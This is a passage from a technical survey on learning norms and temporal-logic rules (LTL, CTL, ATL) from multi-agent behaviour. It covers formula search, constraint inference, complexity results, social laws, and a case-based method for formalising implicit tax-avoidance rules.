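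The norms were also unusually easy to read, because each agent stored its beliefs as a probability for each formula. Agents trained by trial and error don't store these probabilities. An outside observer could apply the same inference to their behaviour, but would have to supply the candidate formulas and a planner that matched the agents' abilities.

### Later work on over-learning

Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, adapted the method to a vertigo clinic, where useless norms could be dangerous. They offer two explanations for such norms. Chance can lead agents to accept rules that rarely apply, and small groups of agents can keep confirming one another's beliefs, as in an echo chamber. These echo chambers can also leave a population with several different sets of norms, which contradicts the assumption that norms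 are shared.

Li and colleagues' agents had to learn two protocols. Doctors must use three particular diagnostic tests, and certain doctors must attend teaching every 31 steps. Each run mixed these protocols with six of 30 invented control rules. Li and colleagues made belief updates smoother and had agents periodically test the rules they believed in. In a run with 20 agents and 5,000 steps, the average belief was 0.87 for the diagnostic protocol and 0.80 for the teaching protocol, the two highest values.

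The task was easier than choosing among 68 rules. The simulation also gave agents 1 point for following either real protocol and deducted 3 points or 1 point for breaking one, so agents could test a rule to learn whether the environment supported it. Li and colleagues describe this as external regulation and acknowledge that agents still need to find the right protocols without it. Such a test would not help identify a norm if nobody rewarded following it or punished breaking it.

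Over-learning also affects agents based on large language models. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found that newcomers to a group copied the members' irrelevant habits along with the norm that the group enforced, even when copying the habits carried a penalty. In one of their designs, the agent estimates what each member believes instead of assuming that everyone knows the norms. Agents with this design still copied irrelevant habits, although attention to sanctions reduced the copying.

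Sanctions can distinguish norms from other regular behaviour. *NormGym* (2026), a set of simulated communities with hidden norms, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions. Under this definition, avoiding a very dirty river would not count as a norm unless agents punished those who moved when it was dirty. It would also exclude all the norms in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, where agents comply without enforcement.

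A learner that chooses from a fixed list of candidate rules can't identify a norm missing from that list, even if it never accepts a false rule. In the apple game, agents might take turns in an orchard, but none of the 68 rules describes taking turns. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) instead has language-model agents propose norms in ordinary language and vote on them while they share a limited resource. The agents can then adopt a rule that no designer anticipated. But these norms lack the exact syntax that lets a program check a history against them, and someone still has to decide what a sentence such as "take only your fair share" forbids.

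## Recovering temporal rules and their exceptions from demonstrations

As Cranefield and Dhiman showed, an observer can search a whole language of rules instead of choosing from a fixed list. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) does this for linear temporal logic (LTL). Its program searches for a short formula that accounts for an expert's actions in a Markov decision process, the one-agent form of a Markov game. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) learns logical rules from experts and lets later rules override earlier ones. Both methods produce rules that people can read, and neither requires observing sanctions.

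### Two objections to learned rewards

Kasenberg and Scheutz give two reasons for learning a formula instead of a reward function. People who teach a robot may find a learned reward function hard to understand and correct. Some moral and social goals also depend on the order of events in ways that a reward function cannot represent. A reward R(s, a, s′) depends on only a single step, so it cannot penalise a robot for staying at the charger for six steps unless the state includes a counter.

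*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) adds that learned rewards can fail when the environment changes slightly. In its grid world, a robot has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. Inverse reinforcement learning found rewards that produced a safe route, but when the researchers removed one charging tile, the route with the highest discounted reward went through the lava. The formula G ¬lava would have ruled out that route on either map.

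### Scoring a formula

To compare formulas, Kasenberg and Scheutz need to measure how badly a trace breaks each one. A yes-or-no answer is too coarse, because it treats a robot that unplugs a rival once like one that does so at every step. They instead use the violation cost, the smallest discounted number of steps that an observer would have to delete for the rest of the trace to satisfy the formula φ:

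Viol_φ(τ) = min Σ_{t ∈ N} γ^t

Here τ is the trace, and the minimum is over every set N of steps whose deletion makes the trace satisfy the formula. Suppose the formula is G ¬unplug, γ is 0.9, and a robot unplugs a rival at steps 2 and 5. Deleting those two steps is enough, so the cost is 0.81 + 0.59 = 1.40.

A formula that is always true has a cost of zero on every trace but explains nothing. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore subtract the cost of acting at random. For m traces, the first objective is:

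Obj(φ) = Σ_i Viol_φ(τ_i) − m × Viol_φ(random behaviour)

The lower this value, the better the formula distinguishes the expert from an agent acting at random. The second objective is to keep the number of symbols in the formula low. The program keeps the two objectives separate. It discards a formula if another is both simpler and a better explanation, and leaves the designer to choose among the rest.

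The search uses genetic programming, which treats each formula as a tree. It starts with 100 formulas and repeatedly swaps branches between them or changes part of one, keeping those that do best on the two objectives. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran it 20 times for each test, with 50 generations per run, and considered only formulas that begin with G.

### What the expert tried to do

The first test world, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. An agent that tries to reach the good state succeeds 1 per cent of the time. In three ten-step demonstrations, the expert tried at every step and succeeded once. The intended formula was "G good", but in 18 of the 20 runs the search returned "G false", which no behaviour can satisfy. The two formulas had the same score because the objective above covers only the states that the expert reached.

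A second version of the objective is the violation cost of an agent that picks at random among the actions the expert took in each situation, again minus the cost of fully random behaviour. With this version, the search returned G good in all 20 runs. In five of them it also returned G (good ∨ X good), which allows a bad state if the next one is good. This formula is weaker than the one the expert was following, yet it scored better (−0.94, against −0.46 for G good), though it is five symbols long instead of two.

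In the second world, CleaningWorld, a vacuum-cleaning robot follows the formula G ((X vacuum) U roomClean), which requires it to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. Its battery is too small for this, so in ten steps it vacuumed four times, used the other six to recharge, and left some dirt behind. The search returned G roomClean and G F roomClean ("the room is always eventually clean") in all 20 runs with both versions of the objective, but never the intended formula. G F roomClean is two symbols shorter than the intended formula and scored slightly better.

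Kasenberg and Scheutz say the simpler formulas arguably describe the robot better, since they lead to identical behaviour. But the difference matters for identifying norms, because "keep vacuuming" prescribes an action, while "the room is clean" describes an outcome. Under Dell'Anna and colleagues' distinction, the first could be a norm and the second is closer to a goal. A preference for short formulas will favour the goal whenever the behaviour fits both.

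CleaningWorld has only 77 states, but the search with the second objective took about nine hours on average. Four such robots would have about 35 million (77⁴) joint states, and the time for each update grows with the square of the number of states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a simple reward function could express the goal in both worlds, and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably find it faster. The tests therefore show that the method can run, but not that it succeeds where learned rewards fail.

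### Faster scores and imperfect records

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid most of this computation. They score each candidate using only p, the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, and q, the probability that random actions would satisfy it. A candidate must have p at least as high as q, and its score per demonstration is:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

| Candidate | Demonstrations that satisfy it (p) | Random behaviour that satisfies it (q) | Score |
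|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding rule | 90% | 20% | 1.15 |
| Easy rule | 100% | 80% | 0.22 |
| Rule that is always true | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The method selects the demanding rule even though the expert sometimes breaks it, which makes it suitable for norms, since they can hold despite occasional violations. But someone has to supply the candidate rules.

Many programs that learn formulas need examples of bad behaviour as well as good. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, point out that asking a robot's teacher to crash into obstacles can be unsafe. They use only successful demonstrations and assume that the teacher roughly optimises some objective, so a detour that scores worse on that objective suggests that a rule blocked the better route. Under mild assumptions, their method returns the shortest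 formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists.

To handle faulty sensors, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, generate slightly altered versions of each recorded trace and require the formula to fit at least one. Their formulas were closer to the true ones than those of earlier methods. But a real norm violation that changes only one entry in the record could look like a sensor error. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) argues that example traces are not enough when chance affects behaviour, and learns from a formal model of the system instead. An observer of a learning population rarely has such a model.

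Bayesian inference can also produce formulas from demonstrations. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) combines three kinds of clause: something must always hold, something must eventually happen, or one thing must happen before another. The researchers recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. The most probable formula contained all the real rules, but it also required the fork to go down before the spoon, which was only a habit. People had broken this order in only four demonstrations. The researchers had set the model so that one exception cancels the evidence of four compliant cases, so four exceptions could not outweigh the other 67 demonstrations.

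### From differences to logical rules

Symplex is a form of inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the basic idea, in which the learner already knows the expert's reward and looks for the constraint that the expert obeys while pursuing that reward. The learner first finds the best behaviour under its current constraint, then changes the constraint to separate the states it visits from those the expert visits, and repeats both steps.

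Such constraints are often as hard to read as learned rewards, and they apply to particular states, so they may not carry over to a new map. Deane and Ray therefore add inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that account for particular examples, given some background facts. Suppose an observer has marked three cases of unplugging as invalid, and the background facts state that the victim was charging each time. The program might propose:

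invalid(A) :- unplugs(A, R), charging(R).

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and", so action A is invalid if it unplugs a robot R that is charging. The shorter rule invalid(A) :- unplugs(A, R) fits the same three cases. A counterexample, such as an expert unplugging a fully charged robot, would rule it out.

Each round of Symplex has three steps:

1. *Find a difference.* A deep Q-learner, a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each action, identifies an action that it considers best but that the experts never took in that situation.
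2. *Generalise.* ACUITY, an inductive logic programming system, looks for a rule that covers this action and the ones found earlier.
3. *Penalise.* The learner loses reward for every action that the rules cover, and newer rules carry larger penalties.

In a traffic simulation, Symplex learned that a car may not leave the road or enter a junction on a red light. The designers supplied the concepts of road, junction and traffic light.

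### A rule with one exception

A defeasible rule applies by default but allows exceptions. After Symplex had learned to stay on the road, Deane and Ray added demonstrations on a larger map where a pothole blocked the way. Symplex learned a second rule, under which the detour was the only valid action just before the pothole. Leaving the road still carried a penalty, but a smaller one than breaking the new rule, so the car drove round the pothole instead of getting stuck, as it would have under a strict ban on leaving the road.

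The charger rule can have an exception of the same kind. Suppose experts unplug a rival only if its battery is overheating. Symplex might keep the rule above, with a penalty of 2, and add a second with a penalty of 5:

invalid(A) :- overheating(R), not unplugs(A, R).

If unplugging has no other effect on the robot's reward, its choices are:

| Rival's state | Reward for unplugging | Reward for not unplugging | Choice |
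|---|---|---|---|
| Charging normally | −2 | 0 | Do not unplug |
| Charging and overheating | −2 | −5 | Unplug |

The robot behaves correctly, but the two rules contradict each other whenever a charging robot overheats. Someone who reads them also has to know the penalties to tell which one applies. A compliance checker that translated each rule directly into LTL would report a violation whatever the robot did. To avoid this, the exception has to appear in the first formula:

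G ((charging ∧ ¬overheating) → ¬unplug)

Deane and Ray suggest that a person could guide ACUITY towards this kind of rule by rejecting its proposal or giving it an informative example. A robot will still break a rule if it gains more than it loses by doing so, as with Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's penalties.

The three-page extended abstract shows selected rules and a diagram of the car's routes, which is enough to illustrate how an exception can work. It does not give the number of demonstrations, the accuracy of the rules, the training time or any comparison with other methods. Deane and Ray expect human guidance to speed up learning, but report no measurements. They also do not say how often Symplex forbids something that the experts had no reason to do.

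### From one expert to a group

A formula recovered from one robot's traces does not show that the group has a norm, because the robot could behave the same way to pursue its own goal or to avoid retaliation.

Pooling traces from several agents helps only if the agents have something in common. Kasenberg and Scheutz allow several demonstrators if they all have the same objectives. If robots A and B race for a charger, A's traces suggest the goal "A charges first" and B's the goal "B charges first". A search over the pooled traces might find only that some robot charges, and miss both the competition and any rule that limits it.

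Shah, Kamath and colleagues applied their method to 24 simulated air-combat exercises between friendly and hostile aircraft. An expert labelled whether the friendly side had achieved each of three objectives. The method's formulas predicted these labels better than neural networks did. One formula required friendly aircraft to shoot down half the enemy fighters before the strike aircraft released their weapons, which is a condition for one side's success rather than a rule that both sides observe.

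Shah, Lisowska and colleagues separate shared constraints from private preferences. Their program received 20 unlabelled routes across a grid, half from an expert who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. It grouped the routes by preference and looked for cells that both groups seemed to avoid. It correctly identified the water as forbidden, but also marked several harmless cells that neither expert had visited. The program considers only cells that no expert entered, so a single violation would cause it to miss a real norm. The experts also crossed the grid separately, so they never got in each other's way.

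### Constraints in dynamic games

More recent methods account for how agents influence one another. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) studies dynamic games, in which each agent chooses the path over time that best meets its own objective. The paper assumes a local Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by slightly changing its own path while the others keep theirs. If a robot could shorten its path by passing closer to another but does not, some constraint must be stopping it.

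Zhang, Chiu and Chou's method finds every value of an unknown quantity, such as a minimum distance, that is consistent with all the agents' paths. If two robots would pass 3 metres apart even without a rule, any minimum distance up to 3 metres fits their paths. Keeping 3 metres apart is then certainly safe, but the observer cannot tell whether 2 metres would be. The researchers prove that, if its assumptions hold, the method never wrongly certifies a path as safe or unsafe, though it may leave some paths undecided. The method recovered rules about collisions and keeping another robot in sight, both in simulations and with real robots. A method designed for one agent failed to recover the constraints accurately.

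A minimum distance is easy to write as a formula, such as G (distance ≥ 1 metre), but the observer has to know every agent's cost function and the general form of the constraint. The method also assumes equilibrium, which is a poor fit for agents in training. For imperfect demonstrations, it can find the constraint that comes closest to making the paths optimal, but that constraint could still reflect poor steering rather than a rule the agents follow.

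*Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents can infer each other's constraints while they work. Suppose two robots are carrying furniture and only one knows about an obstacle. That robot's safety filter changes its planned movement as little as possible to avoid a collision. The other robot compares the planned and actual movements to calculate where the obstacle is. One observation can be enough, but only if the obstacle is affecting the first robot's movement at that moment. The robots take turns demonstrating, and each knows whose turn it is. Rivals would have less reason to reveal their plans, which an observer needs to measure the correction.

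Evidence of one agent's constraint can also appear in another agent's behaviour. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a helper watches two robots carry an object. One robot has a hidden fault, such as a joint that moves too slowly, and the other may compensate so well that the fault is hard to see in the faulty robot's own movements. The helper therefore scores each possible fault by how well it predicts the actions of both robots. This greatly improved its estimates, and the helper then worked with the faulty robot on a new task almost as well as one that knew the true fault. Robots in a fleet with norms might similarly reveal a rule by planning around each other's restraint.

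These hidden faults are physical limits rather than norms, and the obstacles in the furniture task are not norms either. Constraint inference looks for whatever keeps agents from doing better, so a locked plug and a rule against unplugging can produce the same result. To tell them apart, the observer needs to see a violation or know what the robot can physically do.

Very little of this work studies agents that are all still learning. *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* infers both rewards and constraints from several agents, but its learners are the observers, not the agents they watch. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (2025) notes a lack of studies of dynamic games in which every agent has incomplete information and is learning. Researchers often simplify the problem by treating one agent as the learner and the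 others as fully informed. Each of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents likewise assumes that the others are fully informed. The 2025 paper drops this assumption, but its agents estimate one another's costs rather than their shared rules.

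## Learning formulas about what groups of agents can enforce

The temporal rules recovered from demonstrations describe what happens in a run. When agents share an environment, what they could make happen also matters. *Learning Branching-Time Properties in CTL and ATL via Constraint Solving* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) presents methods for learning formulas that describe this. The most general method uses alternating-time temporal logic (ATL).

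### Three robots at one charger

Suppose robot 3 is at the charger with a low battery. At each step it either charges or waits. Robot 1 either unplugs it or keeps away, and robot 2 either guards the plug or works elsewhere. If robot 3 chooses to charge, its battery at the next step is:

| | Robot 2 guards | Robot 2 works |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 unplugs | charged | low |
| Robot 1 keeps away | charged | charged |

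If robot 3 waits, its battery stays low. Once charged, it stays charged.

ATL formulas list a group of agents, called a coalition, in double angle brackets before a temporal operator. The formula ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩ F charged means that robots 2 and 3 have a joint strategy that leads to *charged* whatever robot 1 does. It is true here because robot 2 can guard while robot 3 charges. The formula ⟨⟨3⟩⟩ F charged is false because robot 1 might unplug robot 3 at every step while robot 2 works. Robots 1 and 2 can keep the battery low forever, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ G ¬charged is true.

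LTL cannot express these differences. In a second fleet where robot 1 can push past a guard, guarding has no effect. Both fleets can produce the same sequences of battery states, in which the battery either stays low for some number of steps and then becomes charged, or stays low forever. No LTL formula about the battery can distinguish the fleets, but ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩ F charged is true only in the first. If the log also recorded actions, an LTL formula could express that guarding and charging together always succeed, G ((guard ∧ charge) → X charged). But someone would have to name that plan in advance, whereas the ATL formula requires only that some plan exists.

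Such formulas show which agents depend on one another. Robot 3 needs either help from robot 2 or restraint from robot 1, and robot 1 can keep robot 3 from charging only if robot 2 does not intervene. ATL can also express whether a rival can retaliate, which an observer needs to know before treating restraint as evidence of a norm.

A coalition may be unable to guarantee an outcome even when its opponents cannot prevent it. Suppose two robots choose between two doors at the same moment and collide if they choose the same one. Neither robot can guarantee that they collide or that they don't. This cannot happen in turn-based games, where at most one agent has a choice in each state.

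### The game and the learning problem

Bordais and colleagues represent each system as a concurrent game structure, which is like a Markov game without rewards or probabilities. The structure has a finite set of states, some of them initial, and lists the facts true in each state. It also specifies which actions each agent can take in each state, and has a function that maps a state and a joint action to exactly one next state.

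A strategy for an agent maps the states seen so far to its next action. Let Out(q, s_A) be the set of infinite runs that can occur from state q when the members of coalition A use the strategies s_A. Then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ is true in q if:

∃ s_A such that ∀ ρ ∈ Out(q, s_A), ρ satisfies φ

With a single agent, ATL becomes computation tree logic (CTL). Only two coalitions remain, the agent and the empty coalition, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ F means that some run reaches a result and ⟨⟨⟩⟩ F means that every run does. CTL cannot distinguish the two fleets either, because they have the same graph of possible moves and differ only in who controls those moves.

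The learner is given a set of good systems and a set of bad ones, all with the same agents, and must find the smallest ATL formula that holds in every good system and in none of the bad ones. A formula holds in a system if it is true in all the initial states, and its size is the number of different sub-formulas it contains. Bordais and colleagues look for the smallest formula because it is easier to read and less likely to overfit the examples. They suggest using the method to explain why some positions in a multi-agent system are good and others bad.

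Suppose the first fleet is good, the second is bad, and *charged* is the only recorded fact. If F counts as a single operator, two formulas of size two separate the fleets: ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩ X charged and ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩ F charged. The first means that robots 2 and 3 can get the battery charged in one step. To rule out that formula, the sample must include a third fleet, also good, in which charging takes two steps.

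### Turning the search into a satisfiability problem

A propositional formula contains only true-or-false variables joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". Programs called SAT solvers look for values that make such a formula true. Bordais and colleagues build a propositional formula Ω_n that has a solution exactly when some ATL formula of size at most n separates the examples. Their program tries n = 1, then n = 2, and so on, so the first solution gives a smallest formula. Ω_n has three parts:

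1. *Structure.* The unknown ATL formula is a graph of n numbered nodes. Variables record which fact or operator each node carries, which lower-numbered nodes it applies to, and which agents are in its coalition. For ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩ F charged, node 1 carries *charged*, and node 2 carries F with robots 2 and 3 and applies to node 1.
2. *Meaning.* For every node and every state of every example, a variable records whether that node's sub-formula is true there. Constraints make these values follow the definition of ATL.
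3. *Consistency.* The top node must be true in every initial state of each good example and false in at least one initial state of each bad example.

The second part is the most complicated, because it reproduces a procedure for checking ATL formulas inside the propositional formula. Let Pre_A(S) be the states from which coalition A can force the next state to be in the set S. To find where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F p is true, the procedure starts with the states where p is true and repeatedly adds Pre_A of the current set. For ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩ F charged, the three fleets give:

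| Fleet | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | True at *low*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding works | charged | charged, low | charged, low | yes |
| Guarding has no effect | charged | charged | charged | no |
| Guarding works, charging takes two steps | charged | charged, half | charged, half, low | yes |

For G, the procedure starts with the states where p is true and repeatedly removes any state from which the coalition cannot force the next state to be in the set. Either way, the set stops changing after at most as many rounds as there are states, so Ω_n includes a separate copy of the variables for each round.

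The solver must also find the coalition, so the constraints for Pre compare every joint action with every other. The three robots have eight joint actions while the battery is low, so that state needs 64 comparisons. Ten robots with two actions each would have 1,024 joint actions and need over a million comparisons per state. Although Ω_n grows only polynomially with the size of the games, the games grow exponentially with the number of agents.

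If no formula separates the examples, the program would increase n forever. Bordais and colleagues prove that, for full ATL, a separate test can detect this case in polynomial time. The test first marks every pair of states whose facts differ. It then marks further pairs in which a coalition can force an outcome from one state that it cannot force from the other, using the pairs already marked to tell outcomes apart. When it can mark no more, the marked pairs determine whether a separating formula exists.

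They also prove that if a separating formula exists, one exists with at most 2^|Q| sub-formulas, where |Q| is the total number of states in the examples. With 20 states the limit is about a million, so a search can eventually stop but may take a long time. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings*, extend this kind of limit to many other logics. They describe listing candidate formulas one by one as the most efficient technique in practice, although such programs often lack a rule for when to stop. They also propose listing the sets of states in which a formula could be true, instead of the formulas themselves, so that a program never considers separately two formulas that are worded differently but mean the same thing in the examples.

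### Benchmarks

To test the program, Bordais and colleagues chose six CTL formulas from a textbook and six ATL formulas about a train controller from the standard paper on ATL. One of the ATL formulas was ⟨⟨⟩⟩ G (p → ⟨⟨0,1⟩⟩ F q), which means that whenever p is true, agents 0 and 1 together can bring about q. For each sample, they generated random systems and used one of the formulas to sort them into good and bad, which gave 144 samples for each logic. Each ATL sample contained between 10 and 60 games of size 1 to 20.

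Each run had a limit of 2,400 seconds. Bordais and colleagues describe the run times as reasonable for small samples. Run times rose with the number of examples, most steeply for the longer formulas. The until operator, U, was the slowest to encode, and leaving it out improved CTL run times by 46 per cent on average. A simpler encoding for turn-based games improved ATL run times by 52 per cent on average.

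These tests measure speed on artificial problems built to have a short solution. All the ATL games were turn-based, so the faster encoding would not help with robots that act at the same time. The labels also contained no mistakes. A single mislabelled game could force the program to return a longer and less meaningful formula, or none at all.

### How hard the problem is

The formal study of this question began with LTL. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021) showed that, for formulas built only from X and ∧, a polynomial-time algorithm can find one whose size is within a factor of about log(n) of the smallest, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better unless P = NP.

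In *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas*, Bordais, Neider and Roy compare how hard it is in each logic to decide whether a separating formula of size at most B exists. The problem is in NP for all three logics, because a program can check a proposed formula against the examples in polynomial time. If formulas may contain any number of binary operators, such as ∧, ∨ or U, the problem is NP-complete for all three.

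The proof for ∨ uses the hitting set problem, which is to find a small set that shares at least one member with each of several given sets. For example, {1,4} shares a member with each of {1,2,3}, {2,4} and {1,4}. The proof turns each given set into a good example in which only the facts with those numbers are true, and adds a bad example in which none are. The formula a₁ ∨ a₄ then separates the good examples from the bad one. For each good example, any separating formula has to mention at least one fact on which that example differs from the bad one, so the facts in a short enough formula give a small hitting set. A fast way to find short formulas would therefore also solve the hitting set problem quickly.

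The logics differ when the number of binary operators has a fixed limit and U and similar operators are not allowed:

| Logic | X allowed | F and G allowed, but not X | Only F or only G allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| CTL | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| ATL, two agents | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |
| ATL, three or more agents | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

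A chain of operators can produce many more distinct formulas in CTL than in LTL. In LTL, most chains simplify. For example, F F p means the same as F p. In CTL, each X comes with a choice between "some next state" and "every next state", so a chain of 20 X's has about a million versions. Chains of F still simplify in CTL, and *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) shows that without X or binary operators, no formula of size greater than five is needed.

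A second agent prevents some of this simplification. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ F ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ F p means that robot 1 can bring about a state from which robot 2 can bring about p. This can be true even when neither robot can bring about p alone, because the other can refuse to move. With only F and two agents, such chains mostly just alternate between the robots, so there are few to check. With three agents, each step leaves a choice of which agent comes next, so the problem is already hard at a size well below that of most fleets.

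NP-completeness means that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P equals NP, which remains an open question. The expectation that the running time would be exponential relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis in work released on October 26, 2026. Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the work included a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (October 2026) posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. NP-completeness now gives less reason to expect that learning ATL formulas takes exponential time in the worst case.

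Learning may still be slow despite the refutation, because a subexponential running time can grow faster than any polynomial. The translation into Ω_n also creates a very large problem. With 20 games of 20 states each and a formula of size five, the rounds alone require about 42,000 variables. An algorithm that is subexponential in the number of variables could still be slower than trying the short formulas one by one.

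### A full model, and only good examples

Norm identification usually starts from traces, but this method needs the complete game, including the next state for every joint action, even those that no agent ever takes. If robot 1 never tries to unplug a guarded robot, the traces do not show whether guarding works. Researchers who train agents in a small simulated world can extract the complete game from the simulator, but an observer of robots in a warehouse would have to build it.

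The observer may also have only one fleet and no bad one for comparison. Roy and Neider (2023), in *Inferring Properties in Computation Tree Logic*, explain that learning from good examples alone is ill-posed, since the formula "true" holds in every system. For CTL, they look for a formula of limited size that holds in the given system and in as few others as possible. Their algorithm compares the current best formula with each new candidate, constructs an artificial system that satisfies one but not the other, and adds that system to the bad examples to rule out the weaker formula. This removes trivial answers, but the result still describes what is possible in the system, which need not involve a norm.

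An ATL guarantee must also hold without exception. If the guard in the first fleet failed once in a thousand attempts, robots 2 and 3 could no longer guarantee a charged battery at the next step, although they would almost always achieve it. Bordais and colleagues hope to extend their method to probabilistic versions of CTL and ATL.

### Ability and obligation

What a coalition can enforce depends on the game, not on what the agents have learned. The formula ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩ F charged therefore stays true throughout training, whereas rules inferred from behaviour can stop holding when the agents' policies change. For the same reason, the formula cannot show which norms the agents follow. Robot 2 may be able to guard the plug even if it never does and no other robot expects it to.

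Ability still matters for obligations, because a norm should require only what the agent can control. The cooperative charger norm requires robot A to leave when it is fully charged and another robot is waiting. A designer could first check ⟨⟨⟩⟩ G ((full ∧ waiting) → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F away), which means that whenever the obligation arises, A is able to leave at some point. If another robot can block the exit forever, the formula is false and no deadline is fair to A.

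Work on social laws connects norms with ability more directly. In *Social laws in alternating time* (2007), van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge treat a law as a list of actions that agents may not take in certain states. They delete those actions from the game and check whether the law's objective, written as an ATL formula, holds in the remaining game. Designing a law means finding one that achieves a given objective, and deciding whether such a law exists is NP-complete.

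In the first fleet, two quite different laws would let robot 3 charge without depending on anyone's goodwill:

| Law | ⟨⟨3⟩⟩ F charged | ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ G ¬charged |
|---|---|---|
| No law | false | true |
| Robot 1 may not unplug robot 3 | true | false |
| Robot 2 may not work elsewhere while robot 3's battery is low | true | false |

The first law is a competitive norm and the second a cooperative one. Both laws give robot 3 the ability to secure a charge, so an observer who knew only that robot 3 can now do this could not tell which law is in force.

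Deleting the forbidden actions also treats the law as regimentation, since no agent in the reduced game can break it. The results show what a group could achieve if everyone complied, but not what happens when robot 1 unplugs robot 3 anyway, or whether a sanction would stop it.

The same idea could be used to apply the learner to trained agents, though Bordais and colleagues do not test this. A researcher could delete every action that the agents no longer take after training, label the reduced game good and the full game bad, and search for the smallest formula that separates them. If robot 1 had stopped unplugging robot 3, the result might be ⟨⟨3⟩⟩ X charged. This formula would describe how robot 1's restraint helps robot 3, in a form that people can read and a program can check. But it would not show why robot 1 held back, because the reduced game would be the same if robot 1 only feared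 retaliation.

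## Turning judged cases of tax avoidance into a written rule

Some rules exist mainly in the decisions of people who judge individual cases. *Do agents dream of abiding by the rules?* (Fratrič, Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to turn a small number of such decisions into a formal rule. Its main example comes from tax law, where a plan can defeat the purpose of the law even though every step is permitted.

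### Eleven permitted steps

The Double Irish–Dutch Sandwich is a scheme that multinational companies used to avoid tax, and it was legal until 2015. In the example, a US parent company owns intellectual property (IP), such as a patent, and does business in Portugal through a subsidiary. It brings the Portuguese profits home in eleven steps:

1. The parent creates Irish company A, with tax residence in Bermuda.
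2. The parent transfers the IP to Irish company A.
3. The parent creates a Dutch company.
4. The Dutch company receives a licence for the IP.
5. The parent creates Irish company B, with tax residence in Ireland.
6. The Dutch company licenses the IP to Irish company B.
7. Irish company B licenses it to the Portuguese company.
8. The Portuguese company pays royalties to Irish company B.
9. Irish company B pays royalties to the Dutch company.
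10. The Dutch company pays royalties to Irish company A.
11. Irish company A pays royalties to the parent.

The profits arrive as royalties with little or no tax, because a loophole let royalties leave the Netherlands for tax havens such as Bermuda without Dutch withholding tax. (The published list names the parent as the licensor in step 4, although it has just given the IP away. Step 10 suggests that Irish company A was meant.)

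One extra step can make the sequence compliant. If the parent also licenses the IP directly to the Portuguese company, the group has to pay tax on the royalties. Other steps leave the scheme intact. For example, Irish company A could license the IP to a dummy company in another tax haven and collect royalties from it, which would only make the scheme harder to trace.

Fratrič and colleagues call a norm explicit if the system already contains and enforces a formal version of it. An implicit norm makes some behaviour undesired or illegal, but nobody has yet added it to the system. A program can enforce explicit norms in advance by removing forbidden sequences of actions, but authorities can enforce implicit ones only afterwards, case by case. A planner that knows only the explicit norms can therefore be used to find ways around the law efficiently.

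### From a few rulings to a formula

The proposed method uses such a planner to find the gaps and a human expert to judge them. It repeats six steps:

1. *Explore.* An agent searches for the most profitable sequence that satisfies the explicit rules.
2. *Vary.* A program makes small changes to this sequence to produce similar ones, some of which may be compliant.
3. *Judge.* An expert, such as a judge or a team of legal analysts, rules on a few of them. The program chooses which ones to ask about, an approach known as active learning, and prefers cases that seem close to the boundary.
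4. *Spread the labels.* The program estimates the status of the remaining cases from their similarity to the judged ones.
5. *Generalise.* It searches a grammar for an expression that covers many non-compliant cases and few compliant ones.
6. *Accept or reject.* The expert examines the expression. If the expert accepts it, it becomes an explicit rule, and the agent starts looking for the next profitable scheme.

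In step 4, each case v has a score w_v between −1 (non-compliant) and 1 (compliant). The expert's rulings stay fixed at −1 or 1, and the program repeatedly updates every other score to a weighted average of its neighbours' scores:

w_v ← Σ_u W_uv w_u / Σ_u W_uv

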